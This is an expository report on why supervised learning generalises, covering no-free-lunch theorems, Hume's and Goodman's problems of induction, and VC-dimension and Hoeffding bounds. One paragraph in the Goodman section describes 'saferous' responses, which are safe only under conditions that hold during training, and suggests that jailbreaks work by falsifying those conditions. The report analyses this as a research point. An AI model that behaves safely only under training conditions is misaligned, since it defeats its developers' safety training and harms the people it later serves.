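# Why supervised learning generalises from finite data: theory, interpolation and the limits of each

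## The problem of predicting new cases from finite data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program uses examples with known answers to work out a rule for answering new cases. For example, a bank may use its records of which past borrowers repaid to judge the next applicant, and a hospital may use scans that radiologists have already read to interpret new ones. The examples are always finite in number, and they do not logically determine the right answers for cases nobody has labelled. The resulting rules nevertheless often predict well. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about why, and about when relying on such predictions is justified.

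### The setting

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and wants to know, before eating, whether it will be tasty. The person can observe whether the bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and reeking or not. These three features form the *input*. The judgement after eating, "tasty" or "not tasty", is the *label*, and an input paired with its label is a *training example*. Three features with two values each make eight possible inputs.

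A *predictive rule* is a function that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs not among the training examples. In the oatmeal example, a rule labels each of the eight possible inputs tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learning method takes the training examples and returns one rule. The *model class* is the set of rules the method can choose from. It could contain all 256, or only the four that use no information except smell (always tasty, never tasty, tasty when reeking, tasty when not reeking).

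Scoring a rule requires a *loss*, a number for the cost of giving one output when the true label is another. For oatmeal the usual choice is 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical outputs it is often the squared difference. *Training error* is the average loss on the examples to which the method fitted the rule. *Expected error* is the average loss over new cases from a stated distribution, meaning a source that delivers each kind of bowl, with each verdict, at some fixed long-run frequency. For a rule f and examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ):

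training error = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

expected error = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

where E stands for the average over the distribution of the pair (X, Y). Anyone who holds the examples can compute the training error. The expected error depends on the distribution, which in practice nobody knows, and it is the number the person at breakfast cares about.

The *generalisation gap* is expected error minus training error, so expected error equals training error plus the gap. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this identity a tautology, but a useful one, because it splits the task into making the training error small and then dealing with the gap. A small gap alone does not make a rule useful. If half the bowls in a kitchen are tasty, a rule that always answers "not tasty" is wrong on about half the training examples and half of all later bowls, so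 its gap is close to zero.

Suppose now that six bowls, served on six mornings, all tasted bad, and that they covered every kind except the two that are both hot and bright. A method returns the rule "only a hot, bright bowl that does not reek is tasty", which has a training error of 0. If nothing from this kitchen is tasty and the eight kinds arrive equally often, the rule's expected error and generalisation gap are both 1/8. Three other rules fit the six bowls equally well, because the two missing kinds allow four combinations of verdicts.

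### Many rules through the same points

A graph shows the difficulty more starkly. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, start from three observations: the input 4 gives 4, the input 8 gives 8, and the input 11 gives 11. Most people would draw the straight line y = x. But the curve

y = x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

passes through the same three points whatever number c is, since the added product is zero at each of them. (Ebtekar and colleagues take c = 1 and do their sums modulo 19; ordinary numbers make the same point and are easier to plot.)

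| x | Line (c = 0) | Gentle curve (c = 0.01) | Steep curve (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.52 | −352 |
| **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| 6 | 6 | 6.2 | 26 |
| **8** | **8** | **8** | **8** |
| 9 | 9 | 8.9 | −1 |
| **11** | **11** | **11** | **11** |
| 20 | 20 | 37.28 | 1,748 |

The bold rows are the observations, and all three rules have zero training error. At x = 0 the added term equals −352c, so a suitable choice of c gives any value there without changing the fit to the observations. Between x = 4 and x = 11, the gentle curve stays within about 0.2 of the line, so a little measurement error would hide the difference, but by x = 20 it is 17 units above the line.

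Training error cannot distinguish between these rules, so a method needs some other basis for choosing one. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a method prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses the term in this sense, for the properties that make some exact fits preferable to others. The bias may come from the model class, as when a method considers only straight lines, or from a preference within a large class, such as a penalty on bending. For the three points above, preferring the line is an assumption, though it feels too natural to look like one. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that a preference for low-degree polynomials is disastrous for other functions that people also call simple, such as the one that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten.

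### Hume's problem

The philosopher David Hume raised the general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. All bread of a certain appearance has so far been nourishing, and people conclude that the next loaf will be too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument, this step relies on a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume asked what could support that principle. Reasoning independent of experience cannot support it, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. An argument from experience would have to infer that nature will remain uniform because it has been uniform so far, which already relies on the principle. Defending a learning method by its record risks the same circularity. A data scientist might favour an inductive bias because it worked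 on a hundred earlier problems, but the next problem is a new case, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that choosing a bias by its past success is itself a learning problem, with many continuations equally consistent with the record. Hume did not deny that people make such inferences or that the inferences turn out well. Scholars still dispute whether he meant that they lack justification altogether or only that reasoning does not produce them.

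### Three questions about new cases

Whether a rule "works on new cases" depends on where the cases come from, and three different questions often travel under that one phrase.

One concerns *new draws from the same source*. The cook, the supplier and the mix of bowls stay the same, so tomorrow's bowl comes from the distribution that produced the training examples. The usual formal assumption is that cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes separately from one unchanging distribution. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from all eligible US voters. Even there the assumption is hard to satisfy, because some people decline to respond and populations change over time.

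A rule with low expected error can still be wrong throughout a region without data, because expected error is an average over all draws. Suppose one in a hundred bowls is hot and bright, and a rule is wrong about all of those and right about the rest. Its expected error is only 1%, but a guest who always orders hot, bright oatmeal gets a wrong prediction every time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accordingly distinguish error over all draws from error on inputs that did not occur in training. In the six-bowl example, these are 1/8 and 1/2 respectively. The computer scientist David Wolpert argued that error on unseen inputs is the more natural measure of generalisation, while most of learning theory averages over all draws.

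More examples from the same source may eventually include the rare bowls, but they cannot help with inputs that the source has zero probability of producing. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that outside the *support* of the training distribution (roughly, the region where its cases can fall), no number of samples from that distribution is enough to estimate the relation between inputs and labels. Predictions there depend on the inductive bias or on knowledge from elsewhere.

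The remaining question is what happens when conditions change. Suppose the kitchen switches to another supplier, and the cold, dull bowls that used to be bad are now good. The inputs are still familiar, but the relation between input and label has changed. *Distribution shift* means any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases met in use. It includes changes in which inputs turn up and changes in the labels that go with them.

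In practice, a larger change in the inputs does not always come with a larger change in the input–output relation. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting ecosystem fluxes, the exchanges of water and other quantities between land and air. It measures the change in inputs by how well a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs, and the change in the relation by how much prediction error rises after correcting for the different inputs. The two measures ranked the test scenarios differently. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release, the corrected rise in error was pronounced when models had to predict for other periods or temperatures, and smaller for other places. *FLUXtrapolation* treats the two changes as separate modes of failure. The correction needs some overlap between old and new inputs. Where there is none, the training data contain no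 earlier relation to compare with the new one, so the data alone cannot show whether the relation has changed.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

The word "interpolate" causes much confusion in this subject because it has two meanings. In recent learning theory, including Belkin's work, it means fitting every training example exactly, noise included. In ordinary numerical work it means predicting between the data points, as opposed to extrapolating, which is predicting beyond them. The steep curve in the table interpolates in the first sense and gives 26 at x = 6, far from the neighbouring values. A straight line that runs near the observations without touching any of them does not interpolate in that sense, but we can still use it to predict between them.

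Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn against mixing the two senses of interpolation and adopt the geometric one. They count a new case as interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training inputs. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest; for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band pulled around them. When inputs have many features, new draws almost never land inside the hull, even when they come from the same source as the training data. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary, a reason also given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). For points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts the threshold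 for landing inside the hull at about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is about eleven trillion at d = 100, although strictly the theorem describes the limit of large d.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues ran pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through a trained network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, about 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. With 30 numbers, the share fell to about 1%.

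Networks classify images outside the convex hull of their training data well, so being outside the hull is not by itself a sign of trouble. Some defenders of the older view reply that the hull is the wrong shape to consider. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports François Chollet's suggestion that what matters is interpolation on a *latent manifold*, a curved surface of few dimensions on which the data may lie. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) answers this kind of reply by arguing that test images can also fall outside the hull in a network's feature space, and that an image would have to change significantly to get inside. This objection is weaker against Chollet's suggestion than against claims about hulls, because his surface need not be convex.

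In this report, an *interpolating rule* is one that fits every training example exactly; "interpolating" does not mean predicting between data points. *Extrapolation* means prediction for inputs outside the region or conditions that the training data cover. Prediction for a new photograph from the same source as the training set therefore does not count as extrapolation merely because the photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training data.

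### Explaining success and justifying trust

Suppose the breakfast rule does well for a year, and someone then discovers that the bad bowls contained spoiled milk, which the rule had been detecting by smell. This explains the rule's success, but it gave the eater no reason to rely on the rule on the first morning, when nobody knew about the milk. An explanation can use anything learned since, including the fact that the rule worked, while a justification can use only what was available beforehand.

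Hume argued that no reasoning supports the step from past to future, and explained the step by custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, people come to expect heat from flame. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) similarly separates explanation from justification in machine learning. Simple rules may in practice tend to belong to limited model classes, which have good guarantees. This could explain why preferring simple rules usually works, but it doesn't justify the preference, because an equally limited class of complicated rules would have the same guarantees. Sterkenburg also warns that a guarantee about a method, made before the examples are drawn, is not strictly a statement about the particular rule the method produces.

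Practitioners mostly rely on a more direct method: they hold back some labelled examples, test the finished rule on them, and trust it if it does well. A good result is a good reason for confidence about new draws from the same source, as long as that source doesn't change. It gives much less reason for confidence about the hot, bright bowls that never appeared, or about the new supplier.

How much justification one may demand is disputed. Sterkenburg thinks that a justification free of all assumptions is impossible, and that the useful question is how to proceed well from the assumptions one already has. A sceptic can reply that those assumptions need justification too, which leads to a regress, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge.

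The main positions differ over what, if anything, justifies predicting new cases from observed ones. Sceptics hold that data alone favour no prediction over any other, and cite the no-free-lunch theorems and Nelson Goodman's riddle about which regularities to project. Statistical learning theorists answer that random draws from a fixed source make training error a good guide to expected error, provided the model class is limited enough. Advocates of structural theory hold that a claim about the mechanism producing the outputs justifies prediction beyond the observed cases. A more recent school lets the rule fit every example exactly and attributes its success to the smoothness of the chosen fit. The analytic continuation argument adds that if the true relation is an *analytic function*, one equal to its power series around every point, then its exact values on a short stretch determine it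 over an entire connected domain. Advocates of universal simplicity would prefer the rule with the shortest description, whatever the field.

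## The sceptical position: data alone favour no prediction

The four rules that fitted six bowls of oatmeal and the many curves through three points are examples of a general result. If nothing restricts which function could be the true one, a finite set of examples leaves every label possible at every unseen input, and equally many of the functions that fit the examples assign each label. Sceptics rely on results of this kind, which are called *no-free-lunch theorems*.

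### The counting theorem

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and an unknown function assigns one label to each input. Someone observes the true labels at m of the inputs, where m is less than n. Then:

- exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with all the observations;
- at any unobserved input, each of the k labels is the output of exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

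We can prove this by counting the functions that fit the data. A function assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs, and the observations fix m of those labels. Each of the other n − m inputs can take any of the k labels, so k^(n−m) functions fit. Fixing the label of one unobserved input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of those functions remain, whichever label was chosen. In the oatmeal case (n = 8, k = 2, m = 6), two of the four remaining candidates before that choice assign the label "tasty" to the hot, bright, reeking bowl.

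Every function that fits the data would have produced the same observations, so a method that uses only those observations must make the same prediction whichever of these functions is true. At any unobserved input, that prediction is right for one in k of them, however well or badly the method fits the data.

### Nineteen inputs and nineteen labels

In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, the inputs and the labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Arithmetic is modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Each of the other 16 inputs can have any of the 19 labels, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion. The same number of these functions, 19¹⁵ or about 15 quintillion, give each possible value of f(0).

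The function f(x) = x predicts 0 at x = 0. The steep curve from the earlier table, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), equals −352 there. Since −352 = 9 − 19 × 19, the curve predicts 9 in this arithmetic.

The size of its model class is no reason to prefer the first function. The straight lines are a small class, and a small class is unlikely to fit three points by luck, but the second function belongs to an equally small class. Multiplied out modulo 19, the second function is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it is one of the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

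| Model class (a, b, c, d from 0 to 18) | Functions in the class | Functions that fit | Predictions at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax + b | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| x³ − 4x² + ax + b | 361 | 1 | 9 |
| cx³ + dx² + ax + b | 130,321 | 19 | each label once |
| all functions | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | each label 19¹⁵ times |

The leading terms of the second class come from a curve built around the observations, which is a fair objection to choosing that class after seeing the data. The objection would not apply to someone who had chosen it beforehand, however odd that choice would seem. The two classes are the same size and fit the data equally well. The first predicts well and the second badly if the true function is x, and the reverse is true if it is the cubic.

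Testing on held-back examples also doesn't help someone who starts with no preference among functions. Suppose this person picks at random a function that fits the training data, checks it on two held-back examples, and repeats this until a function passes both checks. About one try in 361 succeeds. At each of the fourteen untested inputs, the successful function is right with probability 1/19, the same as a blind guess.

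### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the theorem a second time to argue that the past success of straight lines does not justify preferring them. Suppose a learner faces a series of N problems and even sees the whole function at the end of each one. Each of the kⁿ possible functions can then count as a single label for its problem. After m problems, there are k^((N−m)n) ways to complete the series, and each function comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. If someone learned the full rule for a hundred kitchens and found it to be "tasty unless reeking" every time, all 256 rules would still be possible for the next kitchen, each with the same number of continuations.

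Natural selection might have given people good inductive biases, but this explanation still has to assume an initial bias that selection did not create. Ebtekar and colleagues test the idea on a toy population in which each creature's genes fix one function on the nineteen inputs. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures that answer x survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, just 1 in 19 of these survivors survives a new input on the fourth day. Selection does better only if the first generation already leaned towards suitable functions. They think real biology did start with such a bias, because simple molecular machinery produces some functions far more often than others.

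In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter object that the world is plainly full of structure, and that the theorems contradict experience by treating this structure as irrelevant. They are surely right about the world as observed so far, but the second application of the theorem leaves open whether the structure continues into the next problem.

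### Goodman's riddle

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem without any counting. For some future time t, a thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same supporting cases and no counterexamples, yet they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

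Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time. He added the word *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and so would see green as the artificial property because its definition mentions a time.

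Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that Goodman's riddle would remain even if Hume's problem were solved. Even if we were guaranteed that the future will resemble the past, we would not know in which respect, because the past contains many patterns that continue differently. Goodman tried to identify which predicates are fit for projection, relying largely on which ones people had successfully projected before.

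Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI training. Let E be a condition that holds throughout training but not in use, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Because E holds throughout training, a system trained on safe responses has equally been trained on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by making such a condition false.

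Background assumptions can favour one prediction over another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, emeralds arrive one at a time, and each possible sequence is either all green or green up to some point and blue for ever after. A method that conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears, and then switches, reaches the right hypothesis on every permitted sequence and changes its conjecture at most once. This success depends on excluding the other sequences by assumption, because the green emeralds observed do not rule them out.

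Philosophers disagree about whose argument the theorems capture. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalise Goodman's riddle and that researchers are wrong to trace them to Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do link them to Hume, but only to the first half of his argument, that induction could fail without contradiction. The basic theorem does not prove the second half, that using experience to justify induction would be circular. The count of rival continuations does look more like Goodman's problem.

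### Wolpert's theorem

The best-known theorem, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), compares learning methods by their error on unseen inputs (*off-training-set error*). Roughly, for any two methods A and B, A has the lower expected error on "as many" target functions as B does. The same holds for prior distributions, which assign probabilities to the possible target functions. The result covers losses like the 0-or-1 loss for oatmeal verdicts.

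Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with three breakfasts. Each morning a method predicts "tasty" or "not tasty" from the verdicts so far. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is because, for any given method, each pattern of right and wrong guesses corresponds to exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of yesterday's verdict.

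Wolpert applies the theorem to *cross-validation*, which trains several candidate methods on part of the data, scores them on the rest, and picks the one with the lowest error. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the highest. By the theorem, neither is better across all targets. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct targets on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that no scientist would choose it. The theorem also weights wins by size, so a large win counts for more than a small one. According to a news brief from the Santa Fe Institute, one method can therefore be slightly better in most circumstances if it is far worse in the others.

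### Is it reasonable to average over all functions?

As many functions predict 9 at x = 0 as predict 0. To conclude from this that the two answers are equally likely, we have to assume that every function is equally likely to be the true one. Critics of Wolpert reply that this assumption rules out learning from the start. With two possible labels, it makes each unseen label equivalent to a fresh toss of a fair coin, which no amount of data could help to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point back to the logician George Boole, who in 1854 considered a bag in which each ball is as likely to be black as white. On that assumption, the balls already drawn give no information about the colour of the others.

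"Treat all possibilities alike" is also ambiguous. For three breakfasts, it could mean giving each of the eight histories probability 1/8, so that after two tasty bowls the third is tasty with probability 1/2. It could also mean giving each possible number of tasty bowls, from none to three, probability 1/4 and dividing that evenly among the histories with that number. Three tasty bowls then have probability 1/4, and two tasty bowls followed by a bad one have probability 1/12, so after two tasty bowls the third is tasty with probability 3/4. Either assumption could be called neutral, but only the second allows learning from earlier bowls.

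The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that the first assumption is strongly biased, because over an unlimited run it makes an irregular world certain in advance. He proposes *meta-induction*, which combines prediction methods according to their past success. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objected that Schurz favours the second assumption, and that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict that assumption. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denied this, writing that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior.

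Wolpert defends the averaging more carefully in the 2020 chapter, treating the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions and not as a claim about the world. A method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the different targets. Uneven probabilities therefore help a method only if they are uneven in a way that suits it, and as many priors suit its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this moves the problem from targets to priors, since someone must now justify weighing all priors equally. They also ask what a probability over whole learning situations would be. If it is a degree of belief, it needs a defence like any other. If it is a physical chance, nobody has explained what process generates it.

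Wolpert's strong conclusion that all methods are equally good on average rests on an assumption that nobody has justified. A weaker conclusion doesn't require averaging. It is that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows this for the breakfasts. Whatever computable prediction method we choose, each morning's verdict could be the opposite of its prediction. The method would then always be wrong, while a second program that runs it and reverses its answers would always be right.

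Similar results hold for examples drawn at random. A textbook theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David shows that when the training set is no larger than half the number of possible inputs, every method has an expected error of at least about 1/4 in some situation where another method has no error. The cases in that situation are evenly distributed, but *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a version for uneven distributions, under a condition on the size of the training set.

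### Justification relative to a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker conclusion but deny that it leaves standard methods without justification. The theorems concern *data-only* methods, which turn examples directly into a rule. Many standard methods also need a model class, which the user must supply. Whether such a method works well can't be answered without specifying the class, but one can ask whether it does as well as possible with the class it is given.

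The simplest such method is *empirical risk minimisation*, which chooses the rule in the class with the fewest training errors. For a class of M rules and n examples drawn i.i.d., its expected error is on average at most √(ln M / 2n) above that of the best rule in the class, whatever the distribution. For the four smell-only oatmeal rules and 100 bowls, this bound is about 0.08. The reverse method, which chooses the rule with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the best of its candidate methods, and anti-cross-validation tends towards the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that the sensible method is no better justified than its opposite.

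Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the model class to explain how these guarantees are compatible with Wolpert's theorem. The guarantees ensure a rule close to the best one in the class, but if all functions are equally likely, even the best one is nearly worthless. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples in such a setting, the best and worst rules would both be expected to have an error within about 0.02 of a coin toss, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. The guarantees also concern error over all draws, while the theorem concerns error on unseen inputs, but this difference is seldom the whole explanation. With 40 yes-or-no features spread uniformly and fewer than a million examples, the two kinds of error differ on average by less than about one in a million.

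Wolpert also objects that the guarantees fix one unknown target and average over the training sets it might have produced, whereas a person making a prediction has one known training set and many possible targets. Deriving a statement about those possible targets from the guarantee requires a prior over targets, however large the set of inputs. This is part of the old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. The guarantee can still be a reason to choose one method over another with the same class, but it gives no probability that the current prediction is correct.

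Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply belongs to a wider "local" view of induction. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. Only the first is plausible. A doctor and an astronomer rely on different assumptions, and neither needs to show that nature is uniform in general. John Norton defends a related view, that particular facts about a domain justify the inferences made there.

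### What the sceptic can still say

A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why anyone should trust the model class. The guarantee does not help to choose one. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with an operation that, applied here, reverses the four smell-only rules' predictions for hot, bright bowls. The resulting four rules are rather odd, but the new class has the same size as the old one and the same *VC dimension*, a standard measure of capacity based on how many inputs a class can label in every possible way. The bound on the generalisation gap is therefore the same too. The operation works on any class of two-label rules with any pattern of reversals, so VC dimension gives no basis for calling an individual rule simple or complicated.

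Admitting every rule does not avoid the choice. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, the class of all rules has infinite VC dimension, and Sterkenburg points out that the no-free-lunch result follows from this. A general preference for simple rules is also a choice. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the simplicity preference in recent explanations of exact fitting a substantive assumption about which models are good, one that includes the language used to measure simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues favour short computer programs and accept that this bias comes from outside the data.

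Any earlier findings that the user cites to defend a class relied on assumptions of their own. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same point about procedures for checking whether a way of framing a problem is adequate, since the adequacy of each procedure is also in question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that this regress is a special defect of machine learning, because after a step or two it reaches assumptions that no learning algorithm produced, leaving Hume's original problem. That seems right, although it does not solve Hume's problem.

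The reply is also least convincing for the methods most widely used today. A large neural network can represent almost any function from inputs to outputs, so its model class excludes very little. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that in this case the training procedure favours some functions that fit the data exactly over others. It adjusts the network in small steps and tends to reach solutions that are simple in certain technical senses. The user has not stated a restrictive assumption that someone else could examine and defend.

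## The sampling position: guarantees from random draws

The counting theorem leaves every label possible at every unseen input because it assumes nothing about how the observed cases relate to the new ones. Statistical learning theory adds the premise that all the cases come independently from the same distribution, which can be unknown. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory in the Soviet Union from the 1960s. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, say it was partly motivated by the philosophical question of what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from data.

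The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni presented statistical learning theory to philosophers as one kind of answer to the problem of induction. In *Special Issue III* of the journal *Abstracta*, Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) debated how far it succeeds. On Harman and Kulkarni's view, justifying an inductive method means assessing its reliability, the probability that its conclusions are correct. The theory does this by proving that, whatever the distribution, a suitable method will probably do almost as well as the best rule in its model class, and the user can calculate beforehand how many examples that takes. The proof does not rely on the method's past success, so it avoids the circularity Hume described. It depends on experience only for its premise about sampling.

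### One fixed rule

Suppose someone settles on a rule before looking at the test data and then tries it on n labelled cases. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the average loss is likely to fall from the expected error:

P(|average loss − expected error| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To prove the bound, let Lᵢ be the loss on case i and μ the expected error. If the average loss exceeds μ by at least t, then for any positive s, e^(s × sum of (Lᵢ − μ)) is at least e^(snt). A positive quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Because the cases are independent, the mean of this exponential is the product of n separate means, each at most e^(s²/8). The probability that the average loss is too high by at least t is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). The same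 argument gives the same bound for an average that is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ gives the margin:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.689/20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the rule gets 8% of the cases wrong, its expected error is between 6.6% and 9.4% with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that at most one test set in twenty would give an interval that misses the true value. Four times as many cases would halve the margin, but the number of possible inputs does not affect it.

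This result is compatible with the counting theorem. Some functions that fit the observations would still make the rule do badly on other cases, but if one of them were the true function, those observations would have been an unlikely draw. For example, a rule with an expected error of 10% gets 100 random cases right in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### Choosing among many rules

The margin does not apply to training error, because a learning method chooses its rule after seeing the examples. Suppose 1,000 oatmeal rules all guess by tossing a coin. Each has an expected error of 50%, but on 100 bowls the lowest training error among them will typically be about 34%. That gap of about 16 points exceeds the 13.6-point margin for a rule fixed before seeing the 100 bowls.

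The remedy is to ask for a margin that holds for all the rules at once. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. For a class of M rules, the failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality is therefore multiplied by at most M, and the margin becomes

t = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

| Rules in the class | Margin with 100 examples | Margin with 10,000 examples |
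|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 23.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 points | 3.0 points |

The lucky coin-tossing rule's 16-point gap is within the margin for 1,000 rules. The margin grows slowly with the number of rules because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

A class has *uniform convergence* if, for any margin ε and any failure probability above zero, some number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution, to keep every rule's training error within ε of its expected error. This property justifies empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule with the lowest training error. The chosen rule's expected error is at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most ε above the best rule's expected error. The chosen rule's expected error is therefore within 2ε of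 the best rule's. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, 2ε is 4.6 percentage points.

### Infinitely many rules

Most model classes are infinite. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that even a linear model has parameters that vary continuously, so M is infinite and the union bound gives no useful guarantee. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the different ways a class can label a sample.

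*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* uses the example of judging whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a rule can be a straight line with the mangoes on one side labelled good. There are infinitely many lines, but many of them label a given set of mangoes identically. Ten points, no three of them on a line, have 1,024 possible labellings, and straight lines produce 92 of these. For 100 such points, straight lines produce 9,902 labellings out of about 10³⁰.

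The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n points, the same size as the first. If a rule's expected error is far from its training error, its errors on the two samples will probably be far apart too. But the split of the 2n points into two samples is random, so a large difference is unlikely for any one labelling of the points. There are finitely many such labellings, so the union bound can be applied to them.

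A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of labellings of n points eventually grows no faster than n to the power d, whereas the number of all possible labellings doubles with each point. In one standard version of the resulting bound, every rule in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

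expected error ≤ training error + √(2d ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 mangoes and 95% confidence, the added terms come to 8.6 points for straight lines and about 35 points for a class of VC dimension 100.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, under mild conditions, a class of two-label rules has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg describes the theorem as relating VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence, so that a lower VC dimension allows a smaller sample, greater accuracy or higher confidence. One class with infinite VC dimension contains every rule that memorises the labels of some finite set of inputs and answers "bad" everywhere else. For any consistent sample, some rule in this class has zero training error, however wrong it is about new mangoes.

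The number of parameters in a class of curves does not determine its VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni cite the curves y = a sin(bx), which have two parameters but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can pass above or below any number of suitably placed points in any pattern. They use this example to argue against Karl Popper's suggestion that hypotheses with fewer adjustable parameters are simpler and easier to refute.

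### Trading fit against capacity

Someone who doesn't know how large a class to use can take several, from small to large, and use the data to help choose between them. Vapnik's *structural risk minimisation* divides the permitted failure probability among the classes, calculates a margin for each, and selects the rule with the lowest sum of training error and margin. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, three finite classes and 95% confidence overall, and the second column gives the lowest training error in each class.

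| Rules in the class | Lowest training error | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5.6 points | 25.6% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 7.6 points | 19.6% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10% | 11.3 points | 21.3% |

Empirical risk minimisation over all three classes would choose the rule with 10% training error. Structural risk minimisation chooses the one with 12%, because it has the lowest guaranteed ceiling on expected error. The margin penalises capacity, so this is a form of *regularisation*, the general name for constraints or penalties that limit which rules a method can choose.

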